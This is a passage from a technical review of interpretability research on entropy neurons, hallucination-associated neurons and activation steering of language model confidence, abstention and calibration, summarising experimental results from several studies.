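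The firm calls this the hallucination rate. It depends on what the model does when it is unsure, and doesn't measure overconfidence in token probabilities. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its rate is 50 percent, whether it gave its wrong answers probabilities of 0.4 or 0.99. Developers can train a model to decline without changing the entropy of its other predictions.

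Raising the temperature would not reliably reduce guessing either. A model that always picks the most likely option would decline just as often as before. If the model samples, a higher temperature moves the choice between answering and declining towards even odds. With only those two options, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would make a model that declined 30 percent of the time decline 40 percent of the time, but one that declined 90 percent of the time would drop to 75 percent. An entropy neuron that fired strongly on every hard question could therefore make a cautious model guess more.

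Guessing rates therefore do not help determine whether entropy neurons matter in commercial systems. Finding out would require access to the models' weights and activations, which their developers do not publish.

### Attempts to control entropy directly

No known experiment has tested whether steering entropy neurons improves calibration, abstention or the diversity of text, or reduces hallucination. The closest is an ablation by Kuleshova and colleagues, which lowered the entropy of answers based on documents, but their final method does not steer the neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* measured where answers came from and found that ablation made copying from the prompt slightly more common.

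A direct test would be easy to run on an open model. One could multiply the entropy neurons' activations by a factor chosen on one set of questions, then compare the results on a second set with those of ordinary temperature scaling fitted on the first. Scaling the neurons should outperform temperature scaling if they fire where the model is overconfident, and perform about equally well if they only raise the average temperature. Recording how often the top answer changes would reveal side effects.

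Researchers have also controlled entropy in other ways. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) studied how post-trained models respond when the text contains a token they considered unlikely. It grouped activations by how surprising the latest token was and averaged each group. It then moved the model's activations halfway towards one of these averages in layers 0 to 39. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards low surprise lowered it.

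This shows that entropy can depend on a signal from much earlier in the network, but the experiment used only ten contexts for each level of starting entropy and was not designed to improve calibration. Intervening in forty layers can also change what the model predicts, whereas an ideal entropy neuron changes only how confident the model is.

In reinforcement learning, researchers control entropy for a different reason. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) explains that a model whose entropy has collapsed stops trying alternatives, so it finds fewer correct solutions to learn from. The remedies change how the model is trained. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* traces the collapse mainly to tokens in answers that did better than expected, and adjusts how much those tokens count in the loss.

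Nobody appears to have tried steering entropy neurons during such training, and the effect might not last. If sharper predictions earn more reward, training can increase the norm of the part of the residual stream that sets the logits until it offsets whatever the neurons add.

### Hallucination-associated neurons

Researchers have run more steering experiments on a separate group of neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity predicts hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer. They sampled several answers to each of many trivia questions and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to separate true from false answers, with a penalty that drives most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, fewer than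 one in a thousand, are the H-neurons.

The method selects these neurons for their correlation with false answers. They can lie in any layer and, unlike entropy neurons, need not write into the null space or act through the normalisation step. Results about them are relevant here because they test the wider idea that a few neurons can correct a model's errors.

The H-neurons work moderately well as detectors. In Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier based on them identified false trivia answers with 82.7 percent accuracy, compared with 68.4 percent for the same number of random neurons. But on questions about things that do not exist, the H-neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were less accurate than random neurons, at 43.1 percent compared with 50.6 percent.

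Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the six models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises, relied on misleading documents, gave up correct answers when challenged and followed harmful instructions. The average slope was 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones, apparently in percentage points per unit of the factor. If so, switching the neurons off would reduce compliance by about 2 or 3 points. Some models became less compliant at intermediate factors, so the control is uneven.

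Later studies give little reason to expect more accurate answers from switching these neurons off. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters, using stricter labels:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-neurons off | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
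| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The percentages are the share of correct answers. Switching off the H-neurons lowered accuracy in both models by a statistically significant amount, whereas a cure for hallucination should raise it. On the trivia questions, though, switching off random neurons from the same layers seems to have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4 points lost without the H-neurons.

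Cavus and colleagues also found that the chosen neurons are largely interchangeable with others. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 chosen neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had not chosen. When several neurons carry the same signal, this kind of classifier keeps one more or less arbitrarily. Switching that one off leaves the others still carrying the signal, which could partly explain why the effects are so small.

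The signal also varies with the subject. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors in six domains, including law, finance and computer code, for five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The detectors had an average AUROC of 0.783 (0.5 is chance) in the domain they were trained on, but only 0.563 in the others. This weakens the case for using these neurons to change a model's behaviour, since neurons that fire on errors in one subject may be of little use in another.

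*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports the clearest case of neurons that detect errors but are not useful for correcting them. Intervening on the neurons that detect false medical answers changed the model's output only slightly more than intervening on random neurons did (a difference of 0.0042, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger interventions did not make answers reliably more or less correct, and none of 16 comparisons between models and datasets was significant after correction for multiple tests.

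### Steering whether a model declines to answer

Interventions on abstention have been more successful. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) found small sets of neurons that distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, and steered them to make models decline instead of answer. It also steered models to answer ambiguous questions they had declined. The paper calls this reverse effect reliable, but on one question set the share of direct answers was 56.2 percent in the best case and about 20 percent in the other two. Such neurons respond to a property of the question, which may explain why they affect abstention more than a general change in temperature would.

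*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) comes closer to the idea behind entropy neurons. It steered models' activations to change their internal confidence and observed whether they still answered. It estimated that 67 percent of the effect on abstention came from changes in how confidence was distributed, and 26 percent from changes in the policy for acting on it. So if entropy neurons change this internal confidence, they might affect abstention too. But the study found that the strength of the output distribution does not fully explain when a model abstains.

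*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a reason to expect a gap between the confidence a model states and the confidence implied by its token probabilities. It found a separate direction for each in Gemma 4 31B, with a cosine similarity between 0.35 and 0.48 in the relevant layers. The researchers removed the part of the stated-confidence direction that it shared with the other, then steered with the remainder. Steering towards low confidence still made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

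Part of what controls abstention is therefore separate from token confidence, so changing the temperature would not affect it. This separation may depend on the model. In Gemma 3, the two directions had a similarity of about 0.80, and the researchers did not attempt the same test.

Language models also seem to have separate mechanisms for stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated statements of confidence to a small set of components in the middle and late layers. Within each model, at least 80 percent of these components were the same across datasets. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* builds steering vectors that shift a model's stated confidence as it answers. For a user who sees only the text, adjusting those components or applying steering vectors would be a more natural intervention than changing the last layer's entropy neurons.

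Such interventions can seem to work while making the answers worse. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* steered autoencoder features to try to improve when a model refuses. Changing one feature had no effect. Removing 200 features, 0.3 percent of the total, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of removing random sets, which looked like success. A second model then checked the answers. On questions about things the first model knew, wrong answers had risen from 62 to 77 percent and correct ones had fallen from 8 percent to zero. The model was refusing less and inventing more, which the refusal rate alone could not show.
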